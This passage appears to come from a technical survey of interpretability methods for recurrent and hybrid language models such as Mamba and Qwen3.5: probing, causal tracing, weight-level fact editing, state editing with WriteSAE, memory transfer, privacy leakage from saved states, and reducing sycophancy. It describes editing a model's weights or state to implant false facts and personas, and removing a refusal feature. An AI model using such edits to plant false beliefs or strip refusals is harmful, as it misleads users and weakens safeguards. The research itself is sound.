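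*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of seven models, including four Qwen3.5 hybrids with 2, 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters. The autoencoders for the 27-billion-parameter model have about 80,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at a time. That model is the best candidate for studying refusal and other results of later training, because it is the only one of the seven for which the team trained autoencoders on an instruction-tuned version.

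The team's steering examples show that such features can control dispositions. In one, a model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the active features, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it, which restored the English. In another, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. However, both examples use Qwen3 models, which are pure transformers. The team's toxicity classifier also uses Qwen3 models. In it, a few features identified toxic English text with an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines the share of toxic texts found with the share of flagged texts that are toxic).

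Researchers could use the Qwen3.5 autoencoders to extend the state-swap experiments. After replacing a model's recurrent state with one from a German context, they could look for the first layer at which a German feature becomes active. They would have to identify the feature separately at each layer, because each layer has its own dictionary. This would show where German enters the residual stream, but not how the state stores it. Autoencoders for the state itself require a different design.

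### Causal tracing and fact editing

Causal tracing is activation patching applied to a model's knowledge of facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) traced facts in transformers to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Mamba has no MLPs, so *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) tested whether causal tracing could still trace facts to a particular location.

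They gave Mamba-2.8B pairs of prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and "Pelé professionally played". They copied an activation from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how far this restored the probability of "basketball":

Indirect effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

If the probability is 0.8 in the Jordan run, 0.1 in the Pelé run and 0.45 after patching, the effect is 0.5.

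As in transformers, the two places that mattered were the last token of the name in the early and middle layers and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. In a transformer, MLPs account for most of the effect at the name, and attention accounts for most of it at the end of the prompt. Mamba's state-space output resembled attention, with strong effects only at the end of the prompt. But no part of a Mamba layer specialised in the last token of the name as MLPs do.

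Sharma and colleagues then tried ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one weight matrix. It treats the matrix W as a store that returns a value for each key, and adds a small correction so that the key for a subject returns a new value:

(W + Δ) k* ≈ v*

An edit could, for example, make the model say that Emmanuel Macron is president of England. The edits were tested on three matrices in each Mamba layer: the one that feeds the state-space part, the one that feeds the gate, and the output matrix, which writes to the residual stream. Edits to all three could work in a range of early to middle layers. Edits to the output matrix worked best, while edits to the gate matrix suddenly became unreliable at some middle layers.

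Fact editing carried over to Mamba after researchers found that they could edit the output matrix instead of an MLP. Many hybrids, including Qwen3.5, also have MLPs, so researchers can try editing either. But a successful edit to the output matrix does not show that the recurrent state stored the fact, because the edit changes weights rather than the recurrent state.

Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers which found that the places patching identified were not always the best places to edit. This is another reason for caution in applying the approach to dispositions, because a researcher could trace a persona to one layer and then find that training or editing another layer changes it more effectively.

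Patching has since worked on hybrids, too, although Zeng and colleagues had to patch several recurrent layers together to redirect retrieval in Qwen3.5.

### Attention maps for recurrent layers

An attention map shows how much weight a layer gives to each earlier token. Recurrent layers do not compute such weights, but writing out their update as a sum over earlier tokens, as shown above for Mamba-2, yields an equivalent. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this for the original Mamba. Leaving out the skip term, the output at token i is:

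yᵢ = Σⱼ α̃ᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over j ≤ i

α̃ᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (Āⱼ₊₁ ⋯ Āᵢ) B̄ⱼ

In the notation used earlier, Āₖ is exp(Δₖ A), the decay at token k, and B̄ⱼ is Δⱼ Bⱼ, which sets how token j enters the state.

Mamba's implicit attention weights don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative and need not add up to one. Each channel of a Mamba layer also has its own attention map, which gives about a thousand times as many maps as in a comparable transformer. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get a readable picture, but if a token has a weight of +0.4 in one channel and −0.4 in another, the two cancel and the average hides its effect on both.

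Their explanations of model outputs were about as good as those for transformers of similar size, but the first version left out parts of the layer such as the gate. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) included most of these parts, extended the method to RWKV and other recurrent models, and got better results on Mamba. *LongMamba* (2025) analysed individual state channels with the weights to improve Mamba's handling of long texts.

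The same derivation works for Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5. If Pₖ = αₖ(I − βₖ kₖ kₖᵀ) is what token k does to the existing state, the weight that the reading at token t gives to the value from token s is:

w(t, s) = βₛ kₛᵀ Pₛ₊₁ Pₛ₊₂ ⋯ Pₜ qₜ

Suppose token s writes with strength 1 under the key (1, 0), and the query at the next token is also (1, 0). With a forget gate of 0.9 and a write strength of 0.5 at that next token, the weight on token s is 0.9 if the next token's key is perpendicular to (1, 0), but 0.45 if the key is the same. The map therefore reflects overwriting as well as fading.

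For a persona prompt, such a map could show which recurrent heads still read the words "You are a pirate" a thousand tokens later. Like attention maps in transformers, it would not show any pirate content that had already spread to other tokens in lower layers.

### Knockout of information flow

Attention knockout tests whether the output depends on the persona's tokens, which a large attention weight alone does not show. It sets the attention weight between two tokens to zero and measures how the output changes. Sharma and colleagues could not do this cleanly in Mamba, because the short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before they enter the state. Instead, they replaced a token's input to the recurrence with an average, which cut that token off from all later tokens at once.

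*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) achieved finer control by setting individual hidden attention weights to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time. The experiments used 672 facts that all the compared models answered correctly. In Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2, zeroing the weights that connect the last token to the subject's name in the later middle layers clearly reduced the probability of the right answer.

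Other effects depended on the architecture. GPT-2 relied heavily on the first token of the text, as transformers often do, but the recurrent models did not. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2 relied on the relation words ("is owned by") mainly in its early layers, while the recurrent models relied on them in later ones. Testing only the layers known to matter in transformers could therefore miss part of the process in a recurrent model.

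When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from contributing to its own output in the final layers of Mamba, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. This result is hard to interpret, and they don't explain it. The test included only facts that the model already answered correctly, so the intervention may simply have raised the probability of whichever answer the model ranked first.

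Endy and colleagues also divided the state's channels by how fast they decay. Blocking the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fastest third had little or no effect. A disposition that must last through a long reply would presumably depend on slow channels too, but the experiments tested only facts in short prompts.

Knockout could be useful for studying dispositions in hybrids because it does not empty either memory. Researchers could give a model the instruction "Answer only in German" and block later tokens from reading it, first in the attention layers alone and then in the recurrent layers alone. They would also need to account for the convolution, for instance by putting a few neutral tokens after the instruction and blocking those too.

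### Scaling activations in Mamba

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used hidden attention to improve performance. They combined Mamba's hidden states into weighted sums, which they call activation subspaces, and looked for a layer where information seemed to pass through a bottleneck. In Mamba-130M this was layer 20. They multiplied selected activations in that layer by 5 or 2, factors they had chosen using general text. Similar interventions improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

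The method Mohan and colleagues call steering is not evidence about where dispositions are stored. It multiplies activations by a positive number, which strengthens whatever they already represent, whereas a steering vector for French pushes the model towards French. The benchmarks mostly measure question answering and retrieval. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, comes closest to measuring a disposition, but a higher score would not show which part of the model carries the instruction.

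The selection also included 668 of the 768 candidates, so any other choice of 668 would share at least 568 with it. Scaling the whole layer would be a useful control. If that worked equally well, the gain would not depend on the particular activations selected.

### Which tools need a counterpart

| Tool | Use on recurrent and hybrid models | Access to the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Unchanged on the residual stream, though the best place to estimate the direction may differ | Indirect, through what later layers write; direct steering needs a separate state vector |
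| Logit and tuned lenses, probes, sparse autoencoders | Unchanged on the residual stream | Only what a layer has just read; the state needs its own version |
| Causal tracing | Works on the outputs of layers | Requires copying the state separately |
| Fact editing | Works on Mamba's output matrix as well as on MLPs | None, because it edits weights |
| Attention maps | Need hidden attention as a counterpart | Show which tokens a reading comes from, but not what they mean |
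| Attention knockout | Needs hidden attention weights to set to zero | Blocks a token's contribution to a reading |

The limited access matters because a recurrent layer reads only a small part of its state at each token. In Kimi K3, each head's state has 16,384 numbers, and one reading returns 128. In the earlier two-by-two example, the state had rows (2, 0) and (0, 4). A query of (1, 0) returns (2, 0) whatever the second row contains, so no probe on the output could detect a change in that row.

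A persona that affects every sentence must influence the layers' outputs regularly, so tools for the residual stream have a good chance of finding it. A conditional instruction is harder to find. If a user says, "When I mention the weather, switch to German", the recurrent state could hold the instruction for thousands of tokens without any layer reading it. A probe at those tokens might find nothing, even though the model would still switch when the user mentioned the weather.

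An attention layer can also fail to attend to a cached instruction. But the instruction's keys and values are computed directly from the residual stream at its own tokens and do not change afterwards, so a researcher can still probe those tokens later. In a recurrent layer, probing the same tokens shows what the layer wrote to its state at the time, but not how much of it remains after decay and overwriting.

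## Reading and editing the recurrent state directly

Researchers have to examine a recurrent state directly to find out what remains in it. Most tools for doing so date from 2026. They can read words and facts from a state and edit it to change what the model writes next, but none seems to have isolated a persona or a tendency to refuse.

### Why a matrix needs features of its own

Layers write vectors to the residual stream, so a sparse autoencoder trained on it learns features that are vectors. But each token writes a matrix to the recurrent state. In the earlier two-by-two example, a token with key (1, 0), value (4, 2) and write strength 0.5 wrote a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Each such matrix has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The vector (4, 2) cannot replace this write because it doesn't include the key, which later tokens need to retrieve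 the value.

A researcher could unroll a 128-by-128 state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary autoencoder on it, but most of the resulting features could not come from a single token's write, which has rank 1. For example, a 2-by-2 feature with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) has rank 2, so it must combine at least two writes.

WriteSAE, which Young published in May 2026, gives every feature the same form as a write, a bᵀ. The vector a acts as the key and b as the value, so a feature needs only 256 numbers. Young trained a separate set of 2,048 features for each head studied, mainly in Qwen3.5-0.8B, on states recorded while the model read 5,000 web texts. The training objective is:

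L = ‖S − M − Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ bᵢᵀ‖² + λ L_dead

S is the recorded state, M is the average state, and cᵢ is the activation of feature i. The sum includes only the 32 most active features. The last term revives features that have stopped activating, but only 316 of the 2,048 features remained in use in the head Young studied most closely.

### Replacing one write

The objective rewards features that rebuild the whole state, which contains the remains of many writes. Young then tested whether a feature could stand in for one of those writes:

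1. At a token where at least one feature is active, take the most active one.
2. Remove the token's own write from the state, insert the feature scaled by its activation, and let the model continue. The layer's erasure of older content stays in place.
3. Use KL divergence to measure how far the model's output moves from that of an undisturbed run.
4. Repeat the test with the write simply deleted, and again with a random feature in its place.

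| Layer | Learned feature (median divergence) | Write deleted | Random feature | Learned feature beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Replacing a write with its learned feature disturbed the output less than deleting it did at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested, so the features capture something about individual writes. But doing better than deletion is a weak test, and in layers 1 and 17 the replacement still changed the predictions a great deal.

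The size of these effects is also puzzling. Young reports that deleting the 222 features in layer 9 that best match real writes, wherever they were active, raised the model's average loss by only 0.005 bits per token. Young does not explain why deleting a single write matters so much more.

The test also doesn't show that features need to have rank 1 during training. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder on the unrolled state and reduced its output to the closest rank-1 matrix before inserting it. On the same 1,851 positions in layer 9, this method beat deletion 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. In a Mamba-2 model, WriteSAE did better, with 82.9% against 76.3%.

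### Predicting the effect on a token's score

Young also derived a formula for how an edit to the state changes the score of a possible next token. If a researcher adds a bᵀ to the state with strength ε, the predicted change is:

Δ ≈ ε · G · (a · q) · (b · u)

G is the product of the forget gates since the edit, q is the query that reads the state, and u is the direction in the head's output that raises the token's score. The edit has a large effect if G is close to 1, q matches the edit's key, and the edit's value points along u.

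Suppose ε is 0.5, a is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8). Two tokens pass with forget gates of 0.9 and 0.8, so G is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The query is (0.5, 0.3), so a · q = 0.5. The token's direction is (2, 1), so b · u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The predicted change is 0.5 × 0.72 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.36, which multiplies the token's odds relative to any unaffected token by about 1.4. With a query of (0, 1), the edit would have no effect because a · q would be 0.

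The formula omits erasure. If one of the two later tokens had the key (1, 0) and a write strength of 0.5, it would erase half of the edit and reduce the change to 0.18.

Young reports that the formula explains 98% of the variation in the measured effects (median R² of 0.98). Young says in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but explains in an appendix that G was fitted to the data by least squares, which makes a close match much less surprising. In another test, Young wrote directions chosen using the formula into the state at one position. The target token's score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was only 0.16, so the formula predicts the direction of an edit's effect better than its size.

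### Changing what the model writes

In the main generation experiment, Young used the formula to choose a direction that should promote a target word, then wrote it into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of the model's own write. The model then generated 20 tokens. For targets the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the target rose from 33.3% to 100%.

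The 300 trials behind this result came from only 30 prompts, so they are not independent. Target words that did not suit the context never appeared, with or without the edit. The experiment shows that a small edit to the state can produce a chosen word, but it does not test the WriteSAE dictionary, because the edit's direction came from the model's output weights and not from the learned features.

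An experiment on line breaks did use learned features and came closer to changing style. Throughout each 400-token generation in Qwen3.5-4B, Young strengthened features that were most active at the ends of sentences. Over 40 prompts, the average number of line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Strengthening random features at twice the dose raised it to 19.0. Young also tried to change the number of capitalised words using proper-noun features in another layer, but this had no effect, apparently because no feature there responded strongly to proper nouns.

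The features Young describes concern tokens and punctuation. One is active at punctuation next to list numbers, another on pieces of newly introduced names, and a third on continuations of factual statements. None represents a persona, an answer language or a refusal.

### Where WriteSAE fails

The replacement test failed in the larger Qwen3.5-4B. In the head Young tested, learned features beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, no better than chance. The autoencoder reconstructed this model's states more accurately than the smaller model's, so poor reconstruction does not explain the failure. Young suggests training features to match individual writes directly.

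Results on other architectures were mixed. On 2,500 positions in Mamba-2, the features beat deletion 88.1% of the time, but the formula did not predict the effects and the generation edit had no effect in 3,600 trials. The replacement test scored about chance in RWKV-7 and in DeltaNet, a version of the delta rule without a forget gate. Young attributes much of the variation to the shape of each model's writes and treats Mamba-2's writes as diagonal. But in the update rule given earlier, Mamba-2 also writes the product of a key and a value, so the shape of the write may not explain the differences between these models.

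When Young repeated the training with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of individual features recurred, although the proportions of the broad types stayed similar. A researcher who found a "pirate feature" in one training run would therefore need to check that it also appears in other runs.

### Reading words that the state retains

Reading a state is easier than replacing part of it, because only a replacement has to be something the layer could have written. The Jacobian lens in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* flattens the state into a vector and then, like the residual-stream version, uses an average derivative to turn it into word scores.

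One prompt asked which country lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but in one layer of Mamba-2 the lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned. A probe on the residual stream at those tokens could easily have missed it. In a question about the emerald birthstone, by contrast, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never reached the top 100 in the state.

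The study also inserted words into the state and asked the model to name them. The hybrid Nemotron model did so in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, and Mamba-2 in 4 of 99. Using an inserted concept was harder than naming it. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the prompt requires a first name, the right answer is "Isaac", but edits of this kind often made models output the new concept itself. Similarly, an edit for a pirate persona could make the model say "pirate" without making it talk like one.

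### Generating a state from a description

Xiao's DREAMSTATE, from January 2026, produces whole states rather than editing existing ones. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, Xiao mixed states s from one layer of a small RWKV-7 model with random noise ε:

s_noisy = √ᾱ · s + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

The number ᾱ sets how much of the real state remains after noise is mixed in. The network learned to predict the noise from the mixture and a representation of the prompt. To generate a new state, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

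The evidence that these states control behaviour is three sample outputs. Starting from an ordinary state, RWKV-7 wrote advice about speaking to an audience. Starting from a state generated for a storyteller, it suggested games and creative exercises, which Xiao counts as adopting the persona. For the third, Xiao blended the starting noise for two stories, one about perseverance and one about a desert, and the model described a desert as a painting. Xiao gives no success rates and the model has only 100 million parameters, so these examples show little more than that the idea may be worth testing.

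The earlier finding that RWKV-7's states cluster by persona may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the prompts within each group share subjects and vocabulary. The technical personas included a Linux terminal, a SQL terminal and a JavaScript console, and the creative ones included a novelist and a poet. This overlap could produce the clusters even if the state held no tendency to act in character.

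### Moving a memory to a larger model

A state can be useful to a model that did not produce it. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B read 4,096 tokens of a book, then gave its memory to Qwen3.5-9B, which continued without reading the text. The two models' recurrent states have the same dimensions, but their residual streams do not. Villani measured the larger model's loss on the next 64 tokens of each of 64 books, where a lower loss means better predictions.

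| Memory given to the 9B model | Average loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Its own, from reading the text | 2.161 |
| Translated KV cache and directly copied recurrent memory | 2.291 |
| Translated KV cache and translated recurrent memory | 2.368 |
| Translated KV cache only | 3.115 |
| None | 3.246 |
| Both translated memories, from a different book | 3.316 |

Adding the translated recurrent memory to the KV cache reduced the loss by 0.747 and improved predictions for every book. Copying the recurrent memory unchanged worked better than the learned translation, although the translation had reconstructed the 9B model's states more accurately. As with WriteSAE, more accurate reconstruction did not make the state more useful.

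The effect may not come from the recurrent state alone, because Villani moved the buffers of the short convolutions along with the state matrices. The software could not install one without the other. The convolution holds only the last few tokens, so it probably contributes little over 64 tokens, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The KV-only condition also leaves the model with an empty recurrent memory, which may impair it generally. Pairing the right KV cache with the recurrent memory from a different book would be a better control, but Villani swapped both memories together.

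In a second experiment on web documents, Villani added a small trained correction to the transferred memory. The 9B model then predicted the text better than the 4B model that had read it (1.989 against 2.042), though not quite as well as if it had read the text itself (1.913).

Direct copying works, which suggests that these sibling models organise their recurrent states in similar ways. If so, a direction for a persona in the smaller model's state might also work in the larger one. It would also mean that WriteSAE's unstable features come more from how the autoencoder was trained than from disorder in the state. However, Villani tested only base models and always supplied the real next tokens, so nobody knows whether copying the state would preserve a persona.

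### Instructions that remain after the topic changes

Fu, Liu and colleagues reported in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (November 2026) that an observer with partial access to a hybrid's recurrent state could infer private facts and instructions from earlier in the conversation. The observer could still do this, though far from reliably, after 24 further turns on public topics. Operators should therefore protect a saved state as carefully as the prompt that produced it, and clear it between sessions.

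The study also tests how long an instruction can influence a hybrid. Fu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B pairs of conversations that set different rules for responding to the same command. Just before the command, they replaced one conversation's recurrent matrices with the other's and left the KV cache unchanged. In all 384 pairs, the model's scores moved towards the response required by the other conversation's rule.

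The average shift was 1.81 logits, which multiplies the odds of that response by about six. The shift was 2.28 logits with no turns between the instruction and the command, and still 1.59 after 24 turns. The longest conversations had about 950 tokens, many more than the contexts in Afendulev and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the states of only the last six recurrent layers gave nearly the full effect, which fits the earlier evidence that the states of upper layers matter most for prompted behaviour. Replacing the convolution buffers as well did not change the average shift.

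The recurrent state may not have preserved the instruction on its own. Both memories were active during the 24 turns, so attention could have kept retrieving the rule from the KV cache, and higher recurrent layers could have written it into their states again. The experiment also measured scores for particular responses, so the results do not show how often the model's answer changed.

### Editing what enters the state

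Researchers can also change what a layer writes to its state or how long the content lasts. Mia and Amini's adjustment of the decay rates is the least selective example. It changes only one number per head, 768 in total in Qwen3.5-4B, so it cannot single out a persona.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, aimed at sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The model first marks which parts of the prompt merely press an opinion and which contain relevant information. While it reads the prompt again, the method changes the write strength β at the marked tokens:

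β′ = 0.3 β for opinion

β′ = β + 0.5 (1 − β) for information

A write strength of 0.4 would drop to 0.12 for a token that expressed an opinion and rise to 0.7 for one that gave information. The method also adjusts how much the attention layers attend to the same tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, the method reduced the share of answers that followed the user's false claim from 24.5% to 6.0%. Marking the same number of random tokens instead gave a share of 30.2%.

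This is a clear change in a disposition, but the recurrent state may have contributed little to it. He and colleagues always weakened opinions in the recurrent and attention layers together. When they switched off only the strengthening of information in the recurrent layers, the model used information slightly less when it appeared alone (59.3% instead of 62.1%) and slightly more when it competed with an opinion (59.9% instead of 58.2%). The method also worked on Qwen2.5-14B, a transformer with no recurrent state. It only reduces the influence of the words that trigger agreement, so it doesn't change the model's underlying readiness to agree.

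### What a tool for dispositions would need

A tool for dispositions would first have to find a feature for a persona or a refusal in the state. Rank-1 features may be too narrow for this, because each token writes a rank-1 matrix and an instruction such as "You are a gruff old pirate" leaves the sum of several such matrices. A better starting point might be D, the difference between the average states with and without the persona, similar to the difference Paulo and colleagues used for French.

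Researchers could break D into rank-1 parts and test how many they need, and in which heads, to reproduce the persona. They should estimate D from many differently worded descriptions and test it on new ones. Some of the neutral prompts should mention pirates without asking the model to act like one, so that D doesn't just capture the topic.

Editing the state would then have to change the model's behaviour. Adding D to a neutral state should produce pirate talk in answers to ordinary questions, and subtracting it should remove a prompted persona without making the text less coherent. Random matrices of the same size and rank would serve as controls. Researchers would also have to confirm that their software uses the edited state, given the fault that silently discarded it in some models.

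The change would also have to last. To test this, the model could read 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of neutral text after a single edit, then answer a question. Clearing the KV cache just before the question and scoring only the first few words of the answer would isolate what remained in the recurrent state.

Refusal would need a different test of duration, since the weights could write a trained disposition back into the state after an edit removes it. Removing a refusal feature at every token would show whether refusal depends on that feature. To measure how quickly the weights rebuild it, researchers could remove it once and track its return.
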